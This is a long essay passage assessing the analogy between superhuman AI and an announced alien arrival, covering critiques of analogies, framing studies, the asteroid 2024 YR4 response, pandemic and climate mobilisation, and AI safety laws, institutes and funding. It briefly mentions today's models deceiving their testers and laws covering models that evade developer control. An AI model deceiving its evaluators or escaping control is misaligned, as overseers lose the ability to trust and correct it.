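In 2024 Kevin Kohler, a writer on AI policy, examined seven popular analogies for AI. For extraterrestrials he listed five similarities and five differences, so Mill's method would give any further resemblance a 50% probability. But one of the differences combines two points, that people make AI and that AI develops more gradually than aliens would arrive. Counting these separately would lower the probability to 45%, even though nothing about AI or aliens would have changed.

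The table sorts the ten items by whether they bear on the case for preparing.

| Kohler's item | Does it bear on preparing? |
|---|---|
| *Similar:* both could be far more powerful than humans | Yes. Without this there is little to prepare for |
| *Similar:* both have minds unlike ours, shaped by other pressures | Yes. It makes their aims and mistakes harder to foresee |
| *Similar:* both would build power grids and data centres, as humans reshape land for their own needs | Yes, on a large enough scale. It is a way to harm people without meaning to |
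| *Similar:* both would probably be digital, since digital beings travel through space more easily | Barely |
| *Similar:* nobody knows whether either would be conscious | Not for human safety. It affects what people would owe them |
| *Different:* people make AI, have some control over it, and see it develop more gradually | Yes. It changes the odds of arrival and adds ways to prepare |
| *Different:* AI and human society come to depend on each other | Yes, in both directions. People have leverage early on and find it harder to switch AI off later |
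| *Different:* AI learns from human data and shares our languages | Yes, if it makes AI's aims more compatible with ours. Being able to talk to something doesn't guarantee that |
| *Different:* people can inspect and edit an AI's internal connections | Yes. It makes preparation more likely to work, once people can interpret what they see |
| *Different:* contact with aliens would be central and limited, while millions of devices already run AI | A little. It affects who has to prepare more than whether anyone should |

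Several of the differences between AI and aliens make AI less frightening but preparation more worthwhile. If people can correct an AI before it becomes dangerous, the danger may be smaller, but each year of preparation achieves more. An objection can therefore show that the danger is smaller and still leave the case for preparing about as strong as before. This is easy to miss because people who raise these differences usually mean them as reasons to worry less, and those who respond usually argue about the danger.

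Kohler was comparing AI with extraterrestrials in general, so his list does not include the announcement, which is probably the most important difference for the alien arrival argument.

### Barnett's case against analogies

Also in 2024, Matthew Barnett, a researcher who has worked on forecasting AI progress, argued that people who worry about AI should largely stop relying on analogies. In one of his ten examples, Russell says that building AI is sort of like inviting a superior alien species to come and be our slaves forever. In others, Hinton compares AI to nuclear weapons, and the podcast host Rob Wiblin compares studying future AI to working out how octopuses think when only sea snails exist. Barnett objected that listeners mistake such comparisons for arguments, and that speakers often intend them to. He thought the comparisons give the impression that somebody has a specific, credible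 model of how AI will behave, which is often untrue.

Barnett distinguished three uses of analogies. They can explain a new concept, put a picture in someone's head, or serve as an example from a reference class, a set of similar cases used to estimate how often something happens. He accepted the first two uses as long as nobody treats them as evidence. Examples from a reference class can be evidence, but he thought them weak until someone looks for all the relevant cases and not only the ones that suit the conclusion.

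Barnett's strongest objection was that people choose their analogies selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who researches the risks of AI, had repeated a comparison on Wiblin's podcast between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming but could still tear your face off when it grows up. Hinton's tiger cub analogy is nearly the same. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee is enough to show that a well-raised creature *could* turn on its owner, but anyone arguing that AI probably will needs to explain why AI is more like the chimpanzee, which the comparison itself can't do.

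Barnett made the same point about a more technical analogy, which compares AI training to evolution. Some researchers worry that training a system towards one goal will produce a system that pursues another, and they cite evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but produced creatures who want many other things. Barnett asked why they don't compare training to what one person learns in a lifetime. He quoted Quintin Pope, another critic of the analogy, who points out that our ancestors and modern humans are different individuals who each learned in their own surroundings. On that view, evolution is not an example of a system being trained in one environment and then released into another.

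Barnett added that people who worry about AI are quick to criticize comparisons like "AI is like a toaster" or "AI is like Google Maps", and he wanted them to be as strict with their own. He asked for object-level arguments instead of analogies, meaning arguments about AI systems themselves and how people build them. He admitted that his frustration came partly from picturing future AI as developing within human society, but said his main point didn't depend on that picture.

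The theory of analogical argument supports the charge of selective choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the presentation of an analogical argument is "always partisan", since advocates stress the similarities and critics the differences. The charge also weakens the alien argument when it is used to make predictions, because there are no known visits by superior aliens.

### The replies

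Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, answered that whether an analogy is good depends on whether somebody is using it to make a specific point or only to set a mood. Future AI is like aliens, domesticated animals and today's chatbots in some ways, and very unlike each of them in others. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare compared a woman to a summer's day. Objecting that women and summer days are very different would miss the point. Byrnes also complained that Barnett had presented his ten examples without their context, so readers couldn't tell whether the speakers had used the analogies well. He conceded that people who make a valid point with an analogy usually also pick words whose mood helps their side.

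Barnett replied that he met far more resistance when he compared AI to domesticated animals than he thought he would have met for comparing it to aliens, which no one has ever encountered. He also thought the word "alien" implies more than unpredictability. It makes him think of beings with no shared history or concepts, and of ruthless Hollywood species. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people mostly learn from the comparison that they don't know what is coming, since an alien could be friendly, hostile or indifferent. In this commenter's view, a comparison with today's chatbots feels natural and may make people overconfident.

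The commenter's defence works for the 2014 version of the analogy, in which the visitors are neutral, but the objection still holds against Hinton's version, in which the aliens are a Hollywood-style invasion fleet.

Other commenters questioned Barnett's alternative. He had described his expectations as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends, and one of them replied that this was reasoning by analogy "with extra steps". Someone who extends a trend has to choose which trend to use and whether to extend it in a straight line or a curve, and they choose by comparing AI with other things that have grown. A real analogy at least makes the comparison explicit. The objection is partly fair, though Barnett had said that he did not mean his picture of the future as an argument. Unlike the alien analogy, an extrapolation also starts from measurements, and people can check it against next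 year's.

Another suggestion was to offer analogies in pairs, such as a chimpanzee and a golden retriever, and explain where AI belongs between them. The alien analogy could be paired with a friendlier version, in which a far superior civilisation that has learned our languages from our books and helped us by radio for years announces a visit. Most people would probably still want to prepare, but with less dread and more interest in what the visitors wanted. If so, choosing a sinister alien makes people more afraid but has little effect on whether they think they should prepare.

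### Which form survives

The analogy can't support a prediction about superhuman AI, because predicting by analogy requires a known source case and the alien arrival is imaginary. Anyone who wants to show that superhuman AI would be dangerous has to do it with arguments about AI, as Barnett says.

The consistency argument holds up better, and Barnett's critique mostly doesn't apply to it. None of his three uses of analogies is a test of consistency. Someone making that test asks people who would prepare for the aliens to explain why they wouldn't prepare for AI, which doesn't require claiming that AI will behave like aliens. The request is fair, but it can be answered, and AI's uncertain arrival is an obvious place to start. The argument therefore establishes a burden of explanation. This rules out "it's decades away" as a complete reason for doing nothing, since the aliens were decades away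 too, but it doesn't show how much anybody should spend.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between an idea being plausible because it has a certain probability and being plausible because it deserves investigation. Darwin said that his analogy between animal breeding and natural selection made his theory probable only to a very slight degree, but he thought the theory was worth testing against the facts. The alien argument can give us a reason to investigate superhuman AI, but it provides no evidence about how probable superhuman AI is.

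The alien analogy is a harmless illustration for listeners who already have good grounds for concern about superhuman AI, but it is misleading for those who don't. Experiments could test whether it changes how anyone feels.

### Does this kind of message persuade anyone?

The closest evidence comes from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Grace and Young (2024) summarised the main arguments in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, then tried them on the American public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They read one short argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

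In the main poll, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. Estimates started at a mean of 24% and a median of 11%, and the average rose by about 1.3%. One of the eleven texts was a decoy, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising people's estimates, yet people rated it the third most compelling. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

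The "second species" argument was the closest in the set to the alien message. It says that humans dominate other animals through superior abilities and could lose that position to something more able. Grace and Young list Russell among the people who have discussed it favourably. It ranked in the middle of the set. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people using AI to build catastrophic weapons, raised estimates more than arguments about dangerous new beings did. This is weak evidence against using the alien analogy to persuade people, since AI Impacts calls the survey small and scrappy, and the results depended heavily on whether people answered with a slider, a text box or buttons.

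Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, tested how a metaphor changes people's views on policy. They gave people a short report on rising crime in an imaginary city, which described crime as a beast for half of the readers and as a virus for the other half. The statistics were the same. In the first of five experiments, with 485 students, the beast readers leaned more towards catching and jailing criminals, and the virus readers towards tackling poverty and improving schools. In the second, with 347 people recruited online, a single metaphorical word was enough to shift people's answers. The difference between the groups was larger than the one between Democrats and Republicans. Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence, and when asked what had influenced them, people pointed to the statistics. When the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first, it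 had no effect on what people chose to investigate.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) couldn't reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* They ran four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement whichever word they saw. The first three experiments were large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one, so they made the fourth bigger and still found no effect from the metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky repeated their earlier studies in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* and got the effect again. The most likely explanation is that one word has a small influence that appears only under some conditions.

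The alien message may benefit from being more than a single word. *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) pooled the existing studies and found that metaphors shifted political beliefs and attitudes compared with literal wording, and that whole metaphorical concepts did so more than single words. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner) combined 138 experiments on political framing in general and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were small when people met competing frames, as they would outside a laboratory. Harris wanted to change an emotion, which these results suggest framing can do. They give less reason to expect that the emotion will lead people to prepare.

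*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, partly to identify the safety arguments they found most persuasive and their main objections. All had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year, so their answers are a poor guide to what would persuade a TED audience.

None of these studies tested the alien message. A good test would give some people the message and others the same claims about AI without the aliens, then measure how worried both groups were and what they would be willing to pay for. The version without aliens is essential because, in the Dutch and American crime experiments, reading about the problem was enough to change people's minds.

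## Whether humanity would mobilise for aliens, and what it has done about AI

The alien arrival argument depends on the claims that humanity would prepare if aliens announced they were coming and that it isn't preparing for superhuman AI. Nobody has received such an announcement, so evidence for the first claim has to come from warnings about other things. An asteroid warning is the closest match, because it included a date.

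### The asteroid due in 2032

On 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile spotted an asteroid that had flown past Earth two days earlier. Astronomers named it 2024 YR4 and soon found that it had a small chance of hitting Earth on 22 December 2032. Borzych (2025) wrote *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* for NASA, reconstructing the response from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The estimated chance of an impact normally shrinks as observations come in, but this one kept growing and had passed 1% by late January.

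That figure mattered because the people involved had agreed on it years before. The International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an object wider than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. On the evening of 28 January, Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, wrote to the agency's acting head and to FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Her message included the sentence "This is not an exercise." The network warned the UN the next day, its first such warning outside a drill, and the UN's space office told member states on 30 January. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February and fell below 1% two days later. On 24 February the International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) closed the case with the estimate at 0.004%. A year later, according to the network's *2024 YR4* (2026), astronomers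 also ruled out a collision with the Moon.

Humanity did respond to this asteroid. At least 63 observatories and other instruments supplied observations, over the holidays and through a change of US president. But the system had little spare capacity. When wildfires in California forced most of the analysts at NASA's main orbit centre to evacuate, its calculations came to depend on one man working from Idaho. The work was also cheap, since it consisted of observing the asteroid more closely and telling people the results.

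Deflecting the asteroid would have cost far more, and the response to that question was to wait. A second international group advises space agencies on missions, and its guidelines suggest planning should start when an object wider than 50 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years. 2024 YR4 seemed to meet those conditions. On 5 February the group decided it was too early to recommend a mission and postponed the question until the asteroid faded from view in April or May. That was a sensible gamble and it turned out well, but there wasn't much time to spare if it hadn't. Analysts led by Brent Barbee later worked out that a scouting spacecraft could in theory have left in December 2025, but Barbee said nobody can currently get such a mission ready so quickly. In Scientific American's *A Near-Miss with a City-Killer Asteroid Highlights Gaps in Earth's Defenses* (2025),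 the planetary scientist Patrick Michel said that deflecting or destroying it was "not infeasible" but left no room for error.

Crashing a spacecraft into an asteroid does change its path. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, a 170-metre moonlet that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened its 12-hour orbit by 33 minutes. NASA has since reported that the crash also took 0.15 seconds off the pair's 770-day orbit of the Sun. Even a change that small can make an asteroid miss Earth if it happens early enough. But DART was a single test. "We don't have [another] Dart just lying around," the planetary scientist Nancy Chabot said in February 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). By then NASA had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids wider than 140 metres.

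Planetary defence gets modest funding. NASA's budget for it was $296.7 million in 2024, according to the agency's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025). That was 1.2% of NASA's total budget, and less than it spent that year on Dragonfly, a mission to Saturn's moon Titan. Most of the money went to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for dangerous asteroids. For 2026, Congress provided $300 million for the telescope, more than the $266.3 million the White House requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. A spending bill for 2027 contains another $283.7 million, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU, 2026).

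None of this shows what governments would do about a threat that was both large and likely. The nearest thing to a test is a drill that NASA and FEMA held in April 2024, reported in NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024). In the scenario, as Popular Science's *What would we do if an asteroid slammed Earth* describes it, an asteroid between 80 and 800 metres wide has a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038, fourteen years away, and cannot be observed for the next seven months because it is behind the Sun. This is very close to the alien message, except that an asteroid has no sender.

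Participants in the drill expected US leaders to put off acting for as long as there was real doubt about the impact. One predicted that "Congress will tell us to wait", Courthouse News reported. Many wanted as much information about the asteroid as possible, but doubted that anyone would pay for it without first knowing more about the risk, which the information was needed to assess. Waiting would have left less time to reach the asteroid. Lindley Johnson of NASA told Michigan Public (2024) that preparing a spacecraft, finding a launch window and flying to an asteroid "eats up a decade of time pretty fast". The participants were officials guessing how politicians would act, and they may have been too cynical. Terik Daly, a planetary scientist at the laboratory that hosted the drill, said it was an open question what leaders would really do.

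### What people have planned for aliens

Since 1989, scientists who search for signals from other civilisations have had rules for what to do if they find one. Under the current version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), discoverers should first get others to confirm the signal with different instruments. If it holds up, they should tell the public, other scientists and the UN secretary-general. The rules then put off any answer, much like the out-of-office message in Russell's joke. Nobody should reply until international consultations have taken place through the UN and similar bodies, under a procedure left to a separate agreement.

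The silence would at least be deliberate. More than 350 researchers and practitioners took part in revising the rules, according to the International Academy of Astronautics, which also plans a permanent committee with experts in social science, law and ethics. But the academy is a non-governmental organisation with no power over states. Its principles cover detecting aliens and talking to them, and include no plan for a message that gives an arrival date. *SETI Post-Detection Futures* (2025) recommends funding research on how societies would react to a detection, which also suggests that the planning is at an early stage.

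In 2026 Helen McCaw, a former senior analyst in financial security at the Bank of England, wrote to its governor, Andrew Bailey, urging him to prepare for the day the White House confirms that aliens exist, according to The Independent's *Bank of England must plan for a financial crisis triggered by aliens*. She worried about how people would behave. "If banks start failing, the payment system will collapse, and you'll have rioting," she told Bailey, IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Involving Advanced AI Could Trigger A Global Financial Collapse* reported. McCaw thought a plan was missing, but her letter doesn't show that the Bank agreed.

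The expectation that aliens would cause panic, as in McCaw's rioters and Russell's "pandemonium", is an old one. In 1953 a US government panel on flying saucers warned of mass hysteria, and *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* (2025) argues that such warnings have shaped policy ever since, despite little evidence for them. NASA held workshops in 1991 and 1992 on how people would react. According to *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022), participants concluded that reactions would probably vary widely around the world and that past encounters between human societies were an unreliable guide.

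In 2024 Anton, Bohlander and Elliott (2025), in *Contact with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, surveyed people about how they would respond to an alien spacecraft that entered Earth's orbit without making contact. They collected 6,515 usable responses from 88 countries. Of those who answered, 63.6% agreed that they would follow the news and otherwise carry on as usual, and 45.9% that they would stockpile food, so some must have agreed with both. About a fifth would withdraw as much cash as they could. When asked about the effect on human society, 74.9% thought it would be severe or existential. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third of them expected to carry on as usual despite expecting such an effect. Sam Harris confessed to much the same attitude towards AI. The sample was far from representative, since three-quarters of the respondents were men and 60% believed that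 aliens had already visited.

Other studies find that people feel fairly positive about aliens, but mostly about aliens that don't come to Earth. Kwon, Bercovici and colleagues (2018), in *How Will We React to the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life?*, asked about 500 Americans to describe how they would react to news of microbes beyond Earth. The answers contained almost four times as many positive emotional words as negative ones. The same people expected humanity as a whole to react less positively, and the two kinds of word were much closer to even in those answers. But Michael Varnum, who worked on the study, told Drake (2018), in *How Would We React to Finding Aliens?*, that "we wouldn't be happy" if a hostile armada turned up near Jupiter.

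In a British poll in *SETI and Democracy* (2020), 1,127 people said they would vote to make contact after receiving a message, and 263 said they would vote against it. Many people would evidently see the message as an opportunity, which is reasonable when the aliens haven't said what they want. But in a July 2026 survey of 2,000 Americans, reported by Columbia Gorge News (2026), 55% said that society isn't ready to properly comprehend the existence of aliens.

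What people say about an imaginary spaceship is weak evidence of what they would do over 30 years, and even weaker evidence of what their governments would do. Two real emergencies provide better evidence.

### Covid-19 and climate change

In September 2019, an expert board set up by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank warned that the world was not prepared for a fast-moving respiratory pandemic. The WHO declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus on 30 January 2020. Many governments then did little for weeks, and the independent panel that later reviewed the response called February 2020 a lost month.

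After that, governments closed schools and borders, told billions of people to stay at home and committed trillions of dollars to support households and firms. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain authorised a vaccine that December. This response is strong evidence that humanity can mobilise.

But people mobilised without uniting. Rich countries bought up most of the early vaccine doses, and COVAX, the international scheme for sharing them, delivered fewer than half of the two billion it had planned for 2021. The United States and China blamed each other, and in the middle of the pandemic the US president began to pull the country out of the WHO. Many people denied that the disease was serious or refused the vaccine. The WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021. Even after those deaths, WHO member states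 took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and adopted it in May 2025 without the United States.

Climate change is a better comparison than Covid-19 for a threat with decades of warning, since Covid-19 gave people only weeks. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that global warming had begun, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1992. Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have grown by more than half since then. Oil companies funded campaigns to cast doubt on the science, and the United States has twice joined and twice left the Paris climate agreement. 2024 was the first calendar year that was more than 1.5°C warmer than before industrialisation. Countries had agreed in Paris to try to keep warming below that level, though they meant a long-term average.

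The International Energy Agency expected investment in clean energy to reach about $2.2 trillion in 2025, twice as much as in fossil fuels. People did prepare on a large scale, but much of that money arrived only after solar panels and batteries became cheap and preparing was also good business.

The worst obstacle to acting on climate change is that little happens for decades after the warning. Another is that some industries profit from making the problem worse. AI presents both obstacles, but an alien message would present only the first, because no industry would profit from bringing the aliens closer. The world might therefore mobilise for aliens but not for AI, even if nobody misjudged the danger.

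### Whether a common threat unites rivals

Ronald Reagan told the UN General Assembly in 1987 that an alien threat would quickly make the world's differences vanish. *From Extraterrestrial Microbes to Alien Intelligence* suggests that contact could lead people to see themselves as "Earthlings" first, drawing on social identity theory, which holds that people define their own group partly by contrast with others. But only 28% of the 1,114 Americans YouGov polled in November 2025 thought meeting aliens would make the world more united, while 22% thought it would make the world more divided and 20% expected no great difference.

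History supports both groups. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany, but the alliance broke down soon after Germany was defeated. During the Cold War, the Americans and the Soviets worked together to eradicate smallpox. That campaign was cheap, and no country gained anything from leaving the disease alive in another. Cooperation was much worse during the Covid-19 pandemic, when for a while every dose one country secured was a dose another went without.

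Aliens would probably be more like the vaccines than like smallpox. In the same YouGov poll, 74% thought that aliens would probably be far more technologically advanced than humans. A government that struck a private deal with them might dominate its rivals permanently, and one that suspected a rival of trying would have a strong reason to make a deal first. The astronomers' rule against replying would do little to stop a state with a large transmitter. A fleet plainly hostile to everyone might unite people, though perhaps only until somebody tried to negotiate a separate peace. Visitors with unknown intentions, like those in the 2014 article, would be more likely to divide people.

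### If people would not mobilise

People would most likely prepare for the aliens but mobilise late, a less dramatic response than either the article or Russell suggested. Specialists would confirm the message, the UN would circulate it and a few agencies would get budgets in the hundreds of millions. Governments would put off anything expensive until the ships were visible, and then spend on the scale of 2020 while quarrelling. This is a guess from a handful of cases.

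The prediction in the argument would then be partly wrong, but the judgement that people ought to prepare doesn't depend on it. Humanity showed in 2020 that it can mobilise when it is frightened enough, so nobody can reject that judgement on the grounds that humanity is incapable of preparing. Plenty of useful preparation also doesn't need all of humanity, as when one agency ran DART.

The argument does lose some of its force. The joke about leaving the lights on works because readers assume that real people would do better than that. If they would do only slightly better, then neglecting AI reflects how people usually treat large, distant dangers rather than a particular blindness about machines, and accusing them of inconsistency is unlikely to change it. The response to the asteroid 2024 YR4 worked because specialists had set a threshold in advance, so nobody had to win an argument about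 whether a 1% chance of impact was alarming while the estimate was still rising. A poor record of late mobilisation is also a reason to start early, though how early depends on the lead time.

### The AI office in 2014

In 2014, Hawking and colleagues complained only about the shortage of serious research, which is a narrower complaint than people tend to remember. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* also suggests how small the field was. GiveWell, which advises donors on charities, had begun to look into the subject, but paused most of its investigation when it heard that somebody was organising a conference about it.

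In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, since signed by more than 8,000 people, calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" in fields from economics and law to computer security. Much of that research would be worth doing even if superhuman AI never came. Nearly everything governments have done since also mixes preparation for superhuman AI with work that is useful anyway, which makes it hard to measure how much they have prepared.

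### The AI office in late 2026

No government had an institute for testing advanced AI in 2014. Britain set one up in November 2023, with £100 million of initial funding, and the United States announced its own at the same time. A year later, an international network of such bodies launched with ten members, including the European Union. The British and American institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, which reflects more emphasis on national security and, in the American case, on industry. They are now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute still works on the problem that worried Hawking and Russell, and in 2025 it and its partners launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

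The American centre is part of the government's standards agency. According to Granted AI, a service for researchers seeking grants, that agency received $55 million for AI standards and safety research in 2026. This is less than a fifth of what Congress gave NEO Surveyor that year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out AI safety work that other agencies fund.

Governments have acted more through legislation than through spending. Most of the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers present uses of AI such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. Since August 2025 it has also required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the accompanying code of practice says include loss of human control. A Californian law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish their plans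 for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Its definition of a catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, if this could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the outcome as licensing in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to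 release information about the framework, so outsiders can't judge whether the tests cover anything relevant to superhuman AI. Testers could find a dangerous ability in a finished model within 30 days, but they would hardly have time to invent a remedy before its release.

Andrew Bailey, the governor who received McCaw's letter about aliens, has also received one about AI. The chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee wrote to him on 25 June 2026 about frontier AI and cybersecurity. Bailey (2026) answered on 9 July with a personal reply, not an automatic one, and called the subject an area of keen interest for the Bank. But the letter is about the security risks of existing AI models, and a plan for those risks would not cover machines that outperform people at nearly everything.

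The table sorts these measures by the danger they address.

| Measure | Present and near-term harms | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Security Institute | Tests models for help with cyberattacks and weapons | Helps to fund alignment research |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Standards and security testing | Indirectly, by building up skill in testing |
| EU AI Act | Most of its rules | Makers of the most powerful models must assess systemic risks, which include loss of control |
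| Californian law of 2025 | Incident reports and published safety plans | Covers models that evade control, above a threshold of harm |
| US framework of June 2026 | Early government access to models | Unclear while the details are secret |
| Bank of England | Cyberattacks that use AI | No |

The two columns overlap more than the table suggests. An institute that learns to detect when today's models deceive their testers will have a better chance of detecting deception in later ones, and a duty to report incidents may reveal early warnings. Still, most of this work resembles building telescopes to find asteroids. Only the alignment research resembles DART. DART succeeded, but nobody has yet shown that an alignment method works on a system more capable than the people using it.

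### People and money

The number of people working on AI safety has grown from a very low base. Stephen McAleese, who has counted them organisation by organisation, estimated in 2022 that there were about 400 working full-time. In 2025 McAleese put the total at about 1,100, some 600 of them in technical research. These counts depend on what qualifies as safety work, and they probably miss people in universities and companies who do it part of the time. The field has probably grown since 2025.

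Even if each of those 1,100 people cost $500,000 a year, the whole field would cost about $550 million. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together made capital investments of around $400 billion in 2025, more than 700 times as much, and much of it went into data centres for AI. The ratio somewhat exaggerates the neglect, because data centres are more expensive than researchers and also run ordinary services for paying customers. The safety estimate also leaves out the computing power used by safety teams inside AI companies. But if the safety figure were ten times higher, the ratio would still be more than 70 to 1.

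The comparison with asteroids is less lopsided but perhaps more embarrassing. Assuming $500,000 a year for each person working on AI safety, the world spent a little less than twice as much on it in 2025 as NASA alone spends on planetary defence. Yet nobody thinks asteroids have a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 30 years, the lower end of Hinton's estimate for AI. Even if that figure is a hundred times too high, AI would still be a far greater danger than the asteroid 2024 YR4 ever was, which could at worst have devastated one region.

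The 2014 charge no longer holds as worded. Governments, universities and AI companies now do serious research, and Russell's automatic reply would be unfair to the people doing it. The broader complaint, that humanity is not preparing for superhuman AI as it should for superior aliens, is still largely true. Most of the new laws and institutes deal with AI as it is now or will be in a year or two, and the part aimed at superhuman AI is roughly the size of an asteroid programme. That falls far short of mobilisation, though it may be about what people would really do in the first decade after a message from space.

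## Preparing when the date and the probability are uncertain

Whether an effort the size of an asteroid programme is too small depends partly on how likely superhuman AI is and how soon it might come. In the analogy, the aliens announce that they will arrive within a few decades. For AI, both the probability and the date are uncertain, and uncertainty about the date affects preparation differently from uncertainty about whether it will come at all.

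In Harris's version, aliens will certainly arrive in exactly 50 years. If preparing for them takes 15 years, people can safely wait 35 years before starting. But if the aliens are certain to come and could arrive in any year from next year onwards, each year of delay adds to the chance that nobody is ready when they land. When preparation takes a long time, not knowing the date is therefore a reason to start sooner rather than a reason to feel reassured.

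The philosopher Toby Ord applied this to AI in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He worries that government ministers who hear how uncertain the dates are will believe whichever one suits them. That would be like the mayor of a town beside a volcano hearing that it has a 20% chance of erupting next year, then carrying on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ord also thinks ministers can't wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because it probably won't until the change arrives, when only crude responses will be left. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a podcast recorded that July, he lists common errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

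By contrast, the less likely superhuman AI is to arrive at all, the less effort it makes sense to spend preparing, since preparation for an arrival that never happens is largely wasted. But a modest probability can still justify a lot of effort. Homeowners insure against fires that most of them will never have, and they'd pay more if a fire could destroy the whole town. The alien analogy leaves out the question of probability because the message makes the arrival certain.

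### A possible spacecraft

In *AGI x-risk timelines*, Greg Colbourn (2022), who campaigns for a global pause in AGI development, added a probability to Russell's analogy to account for uncertainty. He wrote that if there were a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years, humanity would be doing a lot more than it was doing about AI. In a footnote, he replaced the aliens' email with a sighting by astronomers, who see something that looks like a spacecraft heading roughly toward Earth and estimate a 10% chance that it is one.

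Forecasters usually give as their headline the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not. Colbourn argued that, with the whole world at stake, they should instead give the year by which the chance reaches 10% and treat that as the deadline. In 2022, he meant the deadline for solving alignment.

The deadline had arrived by January 2026, when Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, put the chance of AGI within the year at 10%. In the analogy, this means the aliens had a 10% chance of landing that year. He thought nobody would solve alignment in 2026, so he changed what he wanted people to do by the deadline and called for a global treaty banning superintelligent AI.

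The judgement that we should prepare for aliens doesn't depend on their arrival being certain. Most people who would prepare for an announced arrival would surely still do something about a 10% chance of one. Astronomers warned the UN about the asteroid 2024 YR4 when its chance of hitting Earth had only just passed 1%.

The possible spacecraft is an imperfect match for AI. If the object turns out to be a rock, no aliens are coming, but if AGI doesn't arrive in 2026, it may arrive in 2027 or 2035. Most of the other 90% therefore consists of later arrivals, so Colbourn's version makes the case for preparing look weaker than it is. Astronomers can also settle the matter by watching the object, as they did with 2024 YR4. The AI estimate comes from pooling people's opinions, and another month of asking them wouldn't improve it nearly as much.

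Colbourn took his 10% from a page that combines several public forecasts. It gave an 80% range for the arrival of AGI that began in 2027, which leaves about a 10% chance of something earlier. A commenter called fergusq attacked the questions behind the number, especially two on the forecasting site Metaculus. The easier one counts AGI as having arrived when a single system can do four things:

- pass a version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell the machine from a person
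- match people on a test of working out what pronouns refer to
- score at the 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play

As fergusq pointed out, none of these abilities is dangerous, and a developer could train one network on all of them without making it good at anything else. The harder question adds tasks such as assembling a model car from instructions, but fergusq thought it had the same flaw.

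Colbourn replied that the system had to be unified, and that anything general enough to qualify could also do AI research, improve itself and soon become superintelligent. He admitted that his post had left this step out, and added it. But fergusq thought that "unified" didn't rule out training for the test, and that anyone worried about automated AI research should forecast it directly. Questions about automated AI research are also hard to word. For example, another Metaculus question is about when an AI will be able to build a programming system that can write a speech recogniser from scratch. Some forecasters think this has already happened, because any modern coding model can produce a standard training script.

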